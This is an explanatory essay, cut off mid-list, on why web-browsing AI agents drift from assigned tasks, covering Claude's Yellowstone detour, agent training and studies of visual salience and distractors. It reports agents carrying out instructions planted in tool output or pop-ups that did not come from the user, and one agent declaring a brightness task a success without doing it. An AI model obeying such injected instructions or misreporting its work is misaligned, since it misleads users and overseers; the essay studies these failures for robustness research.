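# Why web-browsing agents may favour visually striking content: misgeneralised goals or deliberate choice

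## The Yellowstone photographs and how a browsing agent works

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser. It reads web pages or screenshots and issues clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, so a user can give it tasks like filling in a form or comparing prices across several shops. Sometimes the agent leaves its task and goes elsewhere, occasionally to content that a person would find attractive. A series of actions that does not serve the assigned task is a detour, whatever its cause. The cause is hard to identify because a misplaced click, a large bright picture, a goal that training instilled by accident and something like a choice can all lead to the same web page.

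The best-known detour dates from October 2024, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could control a computer. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's post explaining the release, describes two "amusing errors" that staff ran into while recording demonstrations. In one, a stray click by Claude stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. The post describes the other in a single sentence, which says that Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and started to "peruse" photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

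Anthropic also posted a short clip on X, Sherwood News reported. Windows Central's *Anthropic shares hilarious demo of Claude AI ditching a coding prompt* reproduces the text of the post, dated 22 October 2024, in which Anthropic described amusing "moments", having earlier written of errors. Readers adopted the same light tone. One person replying on X diagnosed Claude with ADHD, and Frank Landymore, in *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration*, joked about procrastination while warning that it is "perilous to anthropomorphize" such models.

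### What the missing log leaves open

The announcement did not include a record of the model's clicks or the text it wrote before them, and neither appears to have been published since. That leaves the clip and journalists' accounts of it. Landymore describes Claude opening Google and then browsing the photographs, and Windows Central gives the same order of events. If they are right, the photographs were probably not on the screen when Claude stopped coding. A striking picture could then explain why Claude kept looking at the photographs, but would less easily explain why it stopped coding in the first place. However, neither journalist describes what was on the screen just before that, and a browser's start page can also show pictures.

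A log would settle some of these questions. A slip of the cursor would be a very good explanation if Claude clicked a link next to the one it needed, but a poor one if it typed "Yellowstone" into a search box. The text before the first click might include a reason, though not necessarily a reliable one. The log would also show whether the model still had its instructions in view and whether it went back to the code unprompted. Anthropic did not say how many recording sessions passed without incident, so nobody outside the company can work out how rare the behaviour was.

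Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends that developers whose agents act unpredictably keep this kind of record, with the full transcript and the predicted clicks drawn onto the screenshots.

In the meantime, the model's general unreliability deserves some weight as an explanation. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 14.9% for the new model, compared with 70 to 75% for people and 7.7% for the next-best system of the same kind. A model that fails more than five tasks in six will do many odd things simply by mistake. But "peruse" suggests several related actions, such as scrolling through a gallery and opening pictures, and a single mistake would explain only the first.

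### The agent loop

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a vision-language model, meaning that it takes images and text as input and produces text. It has no hand on the mouse. A separate program, which the developer runs, passes pictures of the screen to the model and carries out the commands that come back. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current documentation for developers, illustrates the cycle with a request to save a picture of a cat:

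1. The program sends the user's instruction to the model, along with a list of available actions such as clicking, typing, scrolling and taking a screenshot.
2. The model requests a screenshot, and the program returns one as an image.
3. The model writes a line of text, in this case that it will open the web browser to find a cat picture.
4. It issues a command: a left click at the point (512, 742), counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot.
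5. The program performs the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again. It ends when the model replies without requesting an action, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of GUI Agent*, examined the same model that looked at Yellowstone and wrote its side of the cycle as a formula:

$$Y_t = \Theta(X, I_t, H_{t-1})$$

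Here $Y_t$ is the action at step $t$, $\Theta$ is the model, $X$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the current screenshot and $H_{t-1}$ is the collection of earlier screenshots. The model saw web pages only as screenshots and had no access to their code.

In this formula, the instruction is one of several inputs, and the contents of the screen are another. Nothing in the basic loop checks a click against the instruction before the program performs it, although a developer can add a step in which a person approves important actions. Suppose a misplaced click opens a photo gallery. The model then chooses its next actions from an input that contains both a coding task and a gallery. An agent that is good at recovering from mistakes will close the page, while a poor one may carry on as if it were meant to be there.

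The model also looks at the screen less often than a person would. Anthropic compared its view to a flipbook, because it sees a series of screenshots and can miss short-lived events. According to Hu and colleagues, Claude took a new screenshot only when its reasoning called for one, not after every action. This saves money and time, but a mistake can go unnoticed for a few steps. Anthropic still warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking.

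A more mundane possibility is that the agent loses the instruction. Models process input as tokens, small fragments of text or image, and can hold only a limited number at once. By Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models, a screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, so about 110 to 200 screenshots would fill a model with room for 200,000. Developers therefore delete old material or replace it with a summary, and if the user's instructions are lost in the process, the agent drifts off the task. To an observer, this would look much like losing interest, but it is not known whether anything like it happened during the coding demonstration.

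### Policy, reward and training distribution

Three terms from machine learning help describe more precisely what might have gone wrong. A policy maps the agent's situation to its next action. *PRO-CUA* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers, writes it as $\pi_\theta(t_n, a_n \mid x_n)$. The context $x_n$ contains the instruction, the earlier thoughts and actions, and the latest screenshot. Given that context, the policy $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible thought $t_n$ and action $a_n$. The symbol $\theta$ represents the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

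Because the policy gives each possible action a probability, the same model can act differently when shown the same screen twice. If it had a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its task at each step, it would do so at least once in a thousand steps about 63% of the time. One clip from an unknown number of hours of recording is therefore compatible with a very small tendency to leave the task.

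A reward is the score that training uses to adjust the policy. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), each training case consists of an instruction, a reproducible starting state, and a program that inspects the computer at the end. The policy makes several attempts at each case, the program scores each attempt between 0 and 1, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the score depends only on the final state, an agent that looked at photographs halfway through would still get full marks if it saved the right file before running out of steps.

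Other rewards depend more on the route the agent takes. *PRO-CUA* describes a common scheme that scores each action by how closely it matches an expert's, including the action type and coordinates, so an excursion would immediately lower the reward. Some rewards are less reliable. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) used a vision-language model to judge success from the final screenshot. The model made enough mistakes that correcting for them statistically raised success rates by 5.1 percentage points on average. Anthropic's announcement does not describe the reward, if any, used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet for computer use.

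It does describe the training distribution, the range of situations that a model meets during training. Anthropic taught the model to use a computer on "just a few pieces of simple software", including a calculator and a text editor, and for safety reasons gave it no access to the internet. Claude had presumably seen text and images from many web pages in its general training, so it could read a page, but it had not practised acting on the live web. Anthropic's staff were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software. They had less reason to know what else carried over, because this training never scored the model's behaviour among search results and photo galleries, and so neither encouraged nor discouraged looking at them.

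Newer agents are trained differently. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that trains one policy on both desktop and web tasks. A manager program prepares isolated workspaces with automatic checks, and copies of the agent attempt the tasks there. A learning program then compares the attempts and updates the weights, and the copies continue with the new version. The agent's actions determine which pages it sees, so if it wanders during training, the outcome affects its score. The Yellowstone clip is weak evidence about an agent like this one because it was trained on web tasks.

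### Browsing that only looked like leisure

In August 2026 a second case spread online, and it seemed at first to be the same story. Wes Roth, an AI commentator, posted on 17 August that he was yelling at his agents to stop watching YouTube and get back to work, and that they were blaming their co-workers. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. NDTV reported that one agent kept reopening the site after Roth tried to close it, and that the system searched for the culprit to "kill" it, meaning to end a running process.

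Roth later said he had let Claude Code run fully automatically on his computer while it worked on a wiki and a voice assistant for the video game Escape From Tarkov. He said the agents appeared to be watching videos of the game to gather information for this work, and that the assistant they built turned out well.

The account comes from one user, who gave it cautiously, and the screenshots he shared complicate it. They show the system guessing that an agent had opened YouTube in the browser "instead of using the transcript tool". If that guess was correct, the agent was looking for the right material but used the wrong tool, playing a video in front of its user when it could have fetched the words as text.

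The software developer Simon Willison saw a milder case of unexpected browsing in June 2026. He had asked Claude Code why a dialog box in one of his projects had an unwanted scrollbar, then stepped away. When he returned, a browser window was opening on his machine and navigating to the dialog. He had not asked Claude Code to use a browser, but looking at the dialog is an obvious way to investigate the problem.

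The Yellowstone photographs could have had a purpose of this kind, since a coding project can need pictures and Anthropic published nothing about the demonstration except that it involved coding. But the people who wrote the task watched what happened and classed it as an error, whereas Roth complained before he had worked out what his agents were doing. Their judgement makes a hidden purpose less likely here, though still possible.

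### Six candidate explanations

An agent that turns from its work to attractive content might be doing so for any of these reasons:

1. Execution error: the model misreads the screen, misses its target or loses the instruction.
2. Capture by a salient element: something stands out through colour, size, position or contrast, and its prominence draws the click.
3. A learned proxy goal: the model competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training and comes apart from it on the open web, which is goal misgeneralisation if the training reward was correct.
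4. Imitation: the model reproduces the way people browse, or plays a character who would take a break.
5. Information search: the content serves the task in a way that an onlooker has missed.
6. Deliberate choice: the model represents alternatives, compares what they would bring about and picks this one, with or without any conscious experience.

The imitation idea appeared at about the same time as the clip. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quoted the Yellowstone sentence in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* and suggested, with a question mark, that "engineer takes a random break" is in the training data. The remark reads as a joke, but the mechanism is a serious one, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and people at computers do get distracted and look at pictures of mountains. The guess also fits the narrow training that Anthropic described, since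 practice on a calculator and a text editor is unlikely to have produced a habit of browsing photographs.

Information search differs from the other explanations because browsing that serves the task is, strictly speaking, not a detour. The others can overlap. A stray click may open a page where a bright picture then attracts the next click. An agent can also pursue a learned proxy goal by deliberate choice, since "misgeneralised" describes where a goal came from and whether anyone intended it, while "deliberate" describes how the model produced the action. If training had left an agent with the goal of reaching striking images, and the agent weighed the gallery against the code editor and went to the gallery, its click would be deliberate and would serve a misgeneralised goal.

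## How a page's appearance changes what an agent clicks

Capture by a salient element is the easiest of the six explanations to test, because an experimenter can change how part of a page looks, leave everything else alone and count the clicks. Two research groups did this in early 2026, one by restyling single items on real web pages and the other by editing photographs of products, houses, people and hotels. Both found that appearance substantially affects an agent's choices. It is less clear how far this explains a detour, because every option in these experiments was a legitimate answer to the task.

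### Restyling one item on a page

In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used saved copies of five pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels in San Francisco on Booking, news stories on NPR and hotels near Yellowstone on Expedia. The first item on each page was the target. They rewrote the page's CSS, the code that sets colours, sizes and positions, to produce 48 versions of the target. The versions differed in background colour, text colour, typeface, text size, position on the page, place in the list, the size of the card (the box that holds an item's picture and text), and the sharpness of the card or the picture. The wording stayed the same.

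Four agents then visited the pages, 50 times for each version. One was OpenAI's computer-use agent. The others were UI-TARS, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.1V, small open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. They were told to find the "BEST" laptop, hotel or story on the page, and they could scroll before clicking.

The main measure was the target click rate:

$$\text{TCR} = \frac{\text{trials with a click inside the target's card}}{\text{all trials}}$$

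An agent that clicks the target in 18 trials out of 50 has a click rate of 0.36. The effect of a restyling is the click rate with the new style minus the click rate on the original page.

Coloured backgrounds raised the rate by 11.7 percentage points on average over seven colours. Size mattered too. Compared with a card at 0.8 times its normal size, cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times drew about 12 and 20 points more clicks. The agents differed from one another much more than these averages suggest:

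| Agent | Original page | Highest rate | Target in a sidebar | Target last in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agent | 0.364 | 0.496 (orange background) | 0.055 | 0.008 |
| UI-TARS | 0.256 | 0.409 (larger text) | 0.060 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.320 | 0.680 (larger card) | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| GLM-4.1V | 0.280 | 0.770 (green background) | 0.130 | 0.030 |

For OpenAI's agent, the five most effective changes were all background colours, whereas UI-TARS responded more to text size and typeface. GLM-4.1V clicked the target nearly three times as often on a green background. One shade of purple lowered GLM-4.1V's click rate to 0.060 but raised that of OpenAI's agent to 0.445, which a simple attraction to bright colours cannot explain.

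When Yu and colleagues blurred the whole card, including its text, the rate for OpenAI's agent fell to 0.064 at the mildest setting and 0.020 at the strongest. Blurring or sharpening only the photograph had no statistically reliable effect across the agents and pages, although Qwen3-VL's rate fell from 0.320 to 0.060 when the photograph was slightly blurred. These agents seem to have relied more on an item's words than on its photograph, which counts somewhat against the idea that an attractive picture is enough to draw a click. However, a laptop thumbnail is a poor test of how agents respond to a gallery of mountain photographs.

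### How solid the effects are

Each page supplied only one target, so the experiment tested only five items. Yu and colleagues also ran about fifty significance tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, two or three of those would pass by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.001. Three changes pass it: the orange background, the move to the end of the list and the mildest blur of the whole card. The sidebar fails, with a p-value of 0.277, even though all four agents clicked the target much less often there. Some versions did not apply to every page, which may have left the sidebar with few comparisons.

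Yu and colleagues also had another language model read each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before acting, and record whether it mentioned the target. They interpret the results to mean that effective styles attract the agent's attention. This seems right for targets at the end of the list. OpenAI's agent mentioned the target in 65% of trials on the original page but in only 15% when the target came last, so in most of those trials it either did not reach the target or did not register it.

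The effect of colour is harder to explain in this way. The orange background raised that agent's click rate by 13 points but its mention rate by only two. GLM-4.1V clicked the green item in 77% of trials but mentioned it in only 40%, even though the instructions told the agents to begin by describing every item on the screen. If both figures cover the same trials, it clicked an item that its reasoning had not named more than a third of the time. The effect of colour often didn't show up in the text, so reading an agent's explanation may not be enough to diagnose a detour.

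Yu and colleagues conclude that visual salience is the main influence on agents, while people combine it with checks on what the content means. But they did not test people on their pages. Their comparison relies on earlier research on human eye movements and web design, which used other pages and tasks. Some of their results also do not fit this conclusion well. An agent that depends on legible text is doing more than following bright shapes. Moving the target into a banner or the page header should have made it more prominent, yet the rate for OpenAI's agent fell to 0.205 and 0.190. People also overlook banners because they have learned to expect advertisements there, and an agent trained on human material could have picked up the same expectation.

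### Inferring a utility from choices

A click rate describes one item on one page, so comparing many images is easier with a single scale. Economists have long built such scales from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people choose rather than what they say. Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to vision-language models in *Visual Persuasion*. They assume that a model's choices reflect a latent visual utility, a number attached to each image that observers can't see directly because they see only which image the model chooses.

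The Bradley–Terry model connects the two. If images $a$ and $b$ have utilities $U(a)$ and $U(b)$, the probability that the model chooses $a$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(a)-U(b))}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the utilities, and equal utilities give 50%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if $a$ wins 70% of the time, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A win rate of 90% corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

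The formula also makes a testable prediction. Suppose $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time and $b$ beats a third image, $c$, 70% of the time. The utility gaps add up to about 1.69, so $a$ should beat $c$ about 84% of the time. If $a$ and $c$ were evenly matched, no set of utilities would describe the model's choices. The utilities therefore summarise behaviour, and the summary is less accurate when the behaviour is less consistent. A high utility does not imply that the model wants anything or enjoys looking at the image.

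Utility in this sense also depends on the task. A photograph of an office might make an agent more likely to choose a job candidate but have no effect on its choice of hotel. Cherep and colleagues use the formula to frame their experiment, but report their results as choice probabilities, which they estimated with linear regression.

### Editing the photographs

Cherep and colleagues started with 100 images for each of four tasks: buying a product, recommending a house, hiring a candidate and booking a hotel. The houses had similar prices, and the candidates were synthetic people. The researchers first had an image-editing model make a simple edit to each picture. For products, they told it to make the product "more appealing to shoppers" without changing the product itself.

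The researchers then improved the edits by trial and error, using three methods. In their own method, two edited versions compete:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a panel of judges, compares the two versions in both orders. A vote counts only if the order makes no difference.
2. The judges explain what would have made them choose the loser.
3. A language model uses these comments to write several new editing instructions for the losing version.
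4. The best of the resulting images takes the loser's place, and the contest starts again.

The process stops when the votes are close to even, or after 30 rounds.

Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then chose between pairs of images. Each pair showed two different subjects, such as an edited image of one hotel and an original or edited image of another. Simple edits raised an image's chance of being chosen by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and the two better optimisation methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Gemini 3 Flash had judged the edits during optimisation, but models from other companies preferred them too.

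Cherep and colleagues had a language model describe each change and then summarise the descriptions in stages, to find out what the successful edits had in common. Hotels gained plants, velvet furniture and warm lighting. Houses were shown at dusk instead of in daylight, with lush gardens and without power lines or parked cars. Products appeared in kitchens, gardens and city streets instead of on plain white backgrounds, often in golden evening light. The researchers then gave the editing model these themes as instructions for 20 new images per task, and the results beat simple edits in three of the four tasks. Products needed separate themes for each category, and even then the improvement was small (59.2% against 55.9%) and could have been due to chance.

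The models seem to have picked whatever a good advertisement for each kind of thing would show, rather than following a general preference for nature. Scenery, greenery and warm light bring Yellowstone to mind, but the successful edits for job candidates replaced plain backgrounds with offices and casual clothes with suits. The editing and judging models also influenced the list of themes, because a change they never proposed could not win.

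### People respond to the same edits

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Cherep and colleagues ran the comparison with people. They recruited 154 participants for three experiments. In the main one, 64 people each made 30 choices between original, simply edited and optimised versions of images. The table gives the probability that each version was chosen when shown, for edits made with the researchers' own method. Each comparison involves two of the three versions, so each row adds up to about 1.5.

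| Who chose | Original | Simple edit | Optimised edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.289 | 0.588 | 0.663 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.326 | 0.568 | 0.673 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.304 | 0.536 | 0.677 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.273 | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 0.224 | 0.571 | 0.734 |

The simple edits moved people by 0.30, more than they moved seven of the nine models. Optimisation widened the gap between the original and final versions to 0.37 for people, near the bottom of the models' range of 0.35 to 0.51. The sample is too small to detect minor differences, and the participants were making quick judgements about unfamiliar hotels. Even so, this is better evidence than Yu and colleagues had, and it gives little support to the idea that agents are unusually easy to sway with attractive pictures.

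People and models do not agree on every kind of image. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared people with five vision-language models on 24 pairs of charts and found that their preferences diverged. Judging a chart requires working out what it conveys, and a model that has learned what hotel advertisements look like may have no similar shortcut for charts.

### Some of the edits add real value

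Many of the edits in *Visual Persuasion* added physical features, although the paper's conference summary calls them "simple cosmetic changes". The optimised houses gained patios, swimming pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens, and some of the hotel rooms gained fireplaces and floor-to-ceiling windows. Anyone who believed the pictures would have good reason to prefer these places. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that minor amenities may make part of the shift in choices rational, but say it is hard to work out how much.

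To test whether the edits preserved the identity of what each picture showed, participants were asked to match original images with their edited versions. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed people. This suggests that the edits rarely swapped one product for another, but it doesn't rule out added amenities, because a house is still recognisable after an edit adds a pool that would make it worth more.

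The restyled pages avoid this problem, since an orange background does not improve a hotel room. But websites highlight items to mark them as recommended, selected or on offer, so a sensible agent might treat a coloured card as a weak signal of quality. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to tell the agent that the colours were random and see whether they still affected what it clicked.

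### Evening out the images

If presentation improperly sways an agent's choice, one remedy is to present the options in the same way, which Cherep and colleagues call image normalisation. Before the agent chooses, a model lists the differences between the two images, such as lighting, background and props, and writes instructions for removing them without changing the main object. An editing model then carries out the instructions, and the process can be repeated several times.

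Three passes of normalisation brought the models' choices closer to even than one pass did, but the optimised images kept some advantage. The models also changed their answers more often when the images were reordered, as one would expect if the images had become harder to tell apart. Regression estimates from a test with 40 people imply that they chose the optimised hotel 72% of the time before normalisation and 57% after three passes. For products, the figure fell from 66% to 50%, which removes the advantage.

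Normalisation succeeded partly because it gave the original images some of the optimised features, as well as moving the optimised images back towards their originals. Two hotels can look equally good because a model has added plants to both pictures, but then neither picture shows its hotel accurately. The method is more useful as a diagnostic tool. If an agent's preference disappears once two images share the same lighting and setting, presentation was probably responsible for it.

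### Price, ratings and position

A real page gives an agent much more to go on than colour and photographs. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges, then let Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose. Their statistical model extends the Bradley–Terry formula from two options to eight:

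$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8} e^{U_k}}$$

The utility $U_j$ of each product is a sum of terms for its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, so the sizes of these effects can be compared directly.

All three models preferred low prices and high ratings, as a shopper would. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" badge lowered it to about 8 or 9%. Both badges stand out on the page, but one raised the chance of selection and the other lowered it, so the models must have responded to what the badges mean.

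Position also affected which products the models chose. Each model favoured the top row, but the preferred columns differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the bias. The models still favoured certain positions when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so the bias cannot come from vision alone. Some of the decline that Yu and colleagues saw at the end of the list may therefore have little to do with how the page looked.

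Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people on several of these cues. People's choices shifted by 4 percentage points for order, 5 for ratings, 9.4 for price and 9.9 for persuasive nudges. The largest shifts in the agents' choices exceeded 90 points. Ratings tended to influence the agents most, and when products had equal ratings the agents relied heavily on price. How easily agents are swayed therefore depends on the cue. They can be far more sensitive than people to a number on a page, but about as sensitive to a flattering photograph.

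### Newer models

Agents have changed quickly, and most of the models in these experiments are now old. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with restyled pages or edited photographs on models from the second half of 2026. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026), a study of simulated shoppers, is the closest thing to a replication and includes Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash.

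Kim and colleagues showed the models pictures of shelves holding 12 products, each labelled with a letter from A to L. Every product appeared in every position across the pictures, and the order of the letters varied, so the researchers could separate the effects of product, position and letter on the models' choices. For all three models, the letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by between 2.3 and 8.8.

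The models also favoured the top shelf over the bottom one, by 0.66 to 1.18 on the utility scale described above, which multiplies the odds of a choice by 1.9 to 3.3. Earlier studies found a much smaller effect in people, of 0.11, or 1.1 times the odds. In Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash, the preference follows the order of the input. When Kim and colleagues turned the picture upside down, both models favoured the shelf that was now at the top of the image. When the shelves arrived as separate images in random order, both favoured the one that came first. Allouah and colleagues found similar position effects in text lists.

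When models shopped in a simulated store, a "SPECIAL" sign multiplied a product's sales by 1.40, within the range of 1.37 to 1.54 that real American stores have recorded for displays. The newer results therefore suggest that models are strongly biased towards whatever comes first but respond to promotional signs about as much as people do. They do not show whether an orange background would still change what an agent clicks.

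### From choosing an item to leaving a task

An agent that clicks the hotel with the orange background is still doing its task of finding a hotel. Unlike studies of distraction, these experiments did not offer the agent something irrelevant and measure whether it abandoned its work. The instructions also left room for preference. When a page shows several decent laptops and the user has stated no requirements, a preference for the brightest one does the user little harm and may matter only when the options are otherwise equal.

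Models choose more reliably when the instruction is more specific. When Kim and colleagues specified a need that only one product met, the models chose that product on 90 to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position or letter. Allouah and colleagues found that the newest of the models they tested made almost no errors when asked for a particular brand or colour, or for a product within a budget. A request to write code is similarly specific, and photographs of a national park clearly do not meet it.

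For OpenAI's agent, the orange background added about 0.54 on the utility scale, enough to multiply the odds of a click by 1.7. This allows a rough estimate for the hypothetical agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving its task at each step, if it leaves by clicking an irrelevant picture. If making the picture more striking has the same effect, the chance per step rises to about 1.7 in a thousand, and the chance of at least one such click in a thousand steps rises from 63% to 82%. With the effect that green had on GLM-4.1V, the chance per step would be about 8.5 in a thousand. Over many hours of browsing, salience could therefore make detours noticeably more common even if it almost never overrides the task at any given step. The calculation assumes that colour adds as much to an irrelevant picture as to a relevant hotel, which none of these experiments tested.

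## How irrelevant content draws agents off an assigned task

In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often agents respond to content irrelevant to their task when nobody is trying to fool them. The user asks for something ordinary, and the page contains the usual coupons, adverts and notifications.

### Scoring a single click

Ma and colleagues built 1,198 test cases, each with a goal, a screenshot and a list of possible actions. They labelled each action in advance as serving the goal or following the distractor. In 662 cases, a pop-up box covers a web shop. Another 250 show search results that include a fake one, 176 show recommended products that include an invented one, and 110 show a chat window where messages suggest doing something else.

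The model names its next action, which then counts as faithful, distracted or invalid. An invalid action matches nothing on the list, usually because the model misread the screen. The distraction rate is

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{dist}} = \frac{\text{cases in which the action follows the distractor}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The table shows averages over the four scenarios for four of the ten models. Rows may not add up to 100%, because an answer can match two labels or match an action that is neither faithful nor distracted.

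| Model | Faithful | Distracted | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 9.1% | 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| GLM-4v | 36.7% | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| SeeClick | 31.8% | 6.8% | 47.5% |

SeeClick, a small model trained to operate interfaces, has the lowest distraction rate, but it also fails to give a valid action in nearly half the cases. Those failures leave it fewer chances to act on a distraction, so a low distraction rate means little without the other two columns.

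Ma and colleagues tested this by giving the models a written list of the available actions. On the pop-ups, GPT-4o's invalid actions fell from 6.8% to 0.9%, but its distracted actions rose from 6.5% to 26.0%. Claude's distracted actions rose from 11.9% to 21.7%. On the recommended products, the list made both models slightly less distracted. An agent choosing at random from the pop-up lists would follow the distractor about 57% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude followed it much less often than that, but Qwen-VL-plus followed it 77% of the time. Random error cannot explain Qwen-VL-plus's rate, so something about the pop-ups or the order of the list must have favoured the distractor.

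Only some of these cases are detours. Without the written list, Claude followed the distractor most often among recommended products, in 21.6% of cases, but an agent that clicks an invented keyboard while shopping for keyboards has not left its task. The pop-ups and chat messages are better examples, though even for these, Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write "temptations" closely related to the user's goal. They explained in their instructions that a person watching videos about a computer game might be tempted by an advert for gaming companions, whereas an advert for lipstick would be "useless". Their test therefore contains nothing as unrelated to the task as mountain photographs in the middle of a coding job.

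### Relevance and resemblance

The instructions to GPT-4 are based on the assumption that relevant distractors work better. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *No More, No Less* on newer agents that type commands in a terminal and read the output. These agents encounter almost nothing but text, so visual appeal has little opportunity to influence them.

The researchers took 89 existing tasks and removed a necessary fact from each instruction. They put the fact back in a place where the agent would come across it anyway, such as a comment in a program. Beside it they placed a distractor, an instruction that had nothing to do with the user's goal. An agent that ignores everything it reads will fail the task, and one that obeys everything will follow the distractor. They define distraction resistance as

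$$R = 1 - P(\text{agent carries out the distractor} \mid \text{distractor appeared in its input})$$

Claude Opus 4.7 resisted 94% of the distractors it saw, GPT-5.5 27% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%. Resistance to distraction evidently does not come from general skill, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 solved similar shares of the original tasks (73% and 70%).

In one task, the user wanted missing records recovered from a database, and the distractor was a request to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. GPT-5.5 treated this as a further requirement. Opus 4.7 declined because the request had not come from the user. Across the benchmark, agents often completed the user's task and carried out the distractor as well.

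Mavali and colleagues then varied how closely the distractor matched the task. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to its work, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding workspace, and 50% of those that matched the task itself. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Agents were 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to carry out a distractor when it was placed next to the useful fact.

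The simplest explanation for agents following distractors is that they have to act on some of what they read, and a relevant distractor looks like something the user would want. It doesn't have to be attractive, and saving a kernel version is not. This resemblance to useful content also makes distractors hard to filter out. One defence cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed distractors from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful facts, and the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1%.

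*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points in a similar direction. It tested 19 models on screenshots with harmless, ordinary icons added. Once an icon chosen to suit the screen and the instruction had made a model miss its target, the model clicked that icon in more than 15% of later independent trials. The figure was below 1% for randomly chosen icons, even though they also add visual clutter. Yang and colleagues call the chosen icons "persistent attractors", but the models were still trying to follow the instruction and may simply have mistaken the icon for their target.

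Both studies suggest that a distractor's effect depends mostly on how well it fits the task. Photographs of a national park fit a coding task badly, so they should be among the easier things to ignore, although MiniMax-M2.7 still followed 12% of the unrelated distractors. The distractors in the terminal were also instructions, as were many of the pop-ups and chat messages, whereas photographs contain no instructions. The results are therefore more useful for explaining why an agent might obey a banner than why it would browse a gallery.

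### Losing its place

Content can also end a task without attracting the agent. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) ran eight open mobile agents on 116 phone tasks, first under normal conditions and then with one disturbance per task. Some disturbances put an advert, pop-up or notification on the screen, while others changed the display or interfered with the agent's taps. The overall success rate fell by 13 to 36 percentage points, depending on the agent.

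GUI-Owl-7B failed two tasks for different reasons. In the first, a fake security warning appeared while the agent was supposed to be deleting three recipes from an app. It pressed "Continue", worked through several pages of checks and ran out of steps before it reached the recipes. In the second, it had to turn the screen brightness up to the maximum. It opened the right panel, then dismissed a message notification that appeared. It ended up on the home screen and declared the task a success without adjusting the brightness.

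The agent with the recipes followed the distractor, while the one with the brightness setting correctly rejected it but still failed its task. Liu and colleagues call this latter failure goal memory drift and attribute it to disrupted working memory. However, the agents receive their earlier actions with each new screenshot, and the instruction was presumably still in the input. The brightness agent may instead have taken the home screen as a sign that the task was finished.

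In tests by Liu and colleagues, message notifications reduced the average success rate of six agents from 73% to 13%. They ran each combination once, and the individual rates are all multiples of 20%, which suggests only five tasks. A more compact display cut the same agents' average from 59% to 13%, although it added nothing new to look at. A large drop in success after something appears on the screen is therefore poor evidence that the agent found it appealing.

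Liu and colleagues also had GUI-Owl-7B check, before each action, whether it was repeating a failed action, whether its last action had worked, whether something irrelevant was in the way and whether the current screen still belonged to the task. With the checks, failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 under disturbance and from 44 to 35 without it. Some of the improvement could be luck, but the drop without disturbance suggests that agents also lose track of where they are in a task when nothing distracts them.

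### Which detours are capability failures

A capability failure comes from a lack of skill and not from a different goal. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sorted the failures of agents that operate graphical interfaces into four types:

- Grounding error: the agent means to click the right thing but misses.
- Visual state misunderstanding: it misreads the screen, for example by believing that a menu is open when it is closed.
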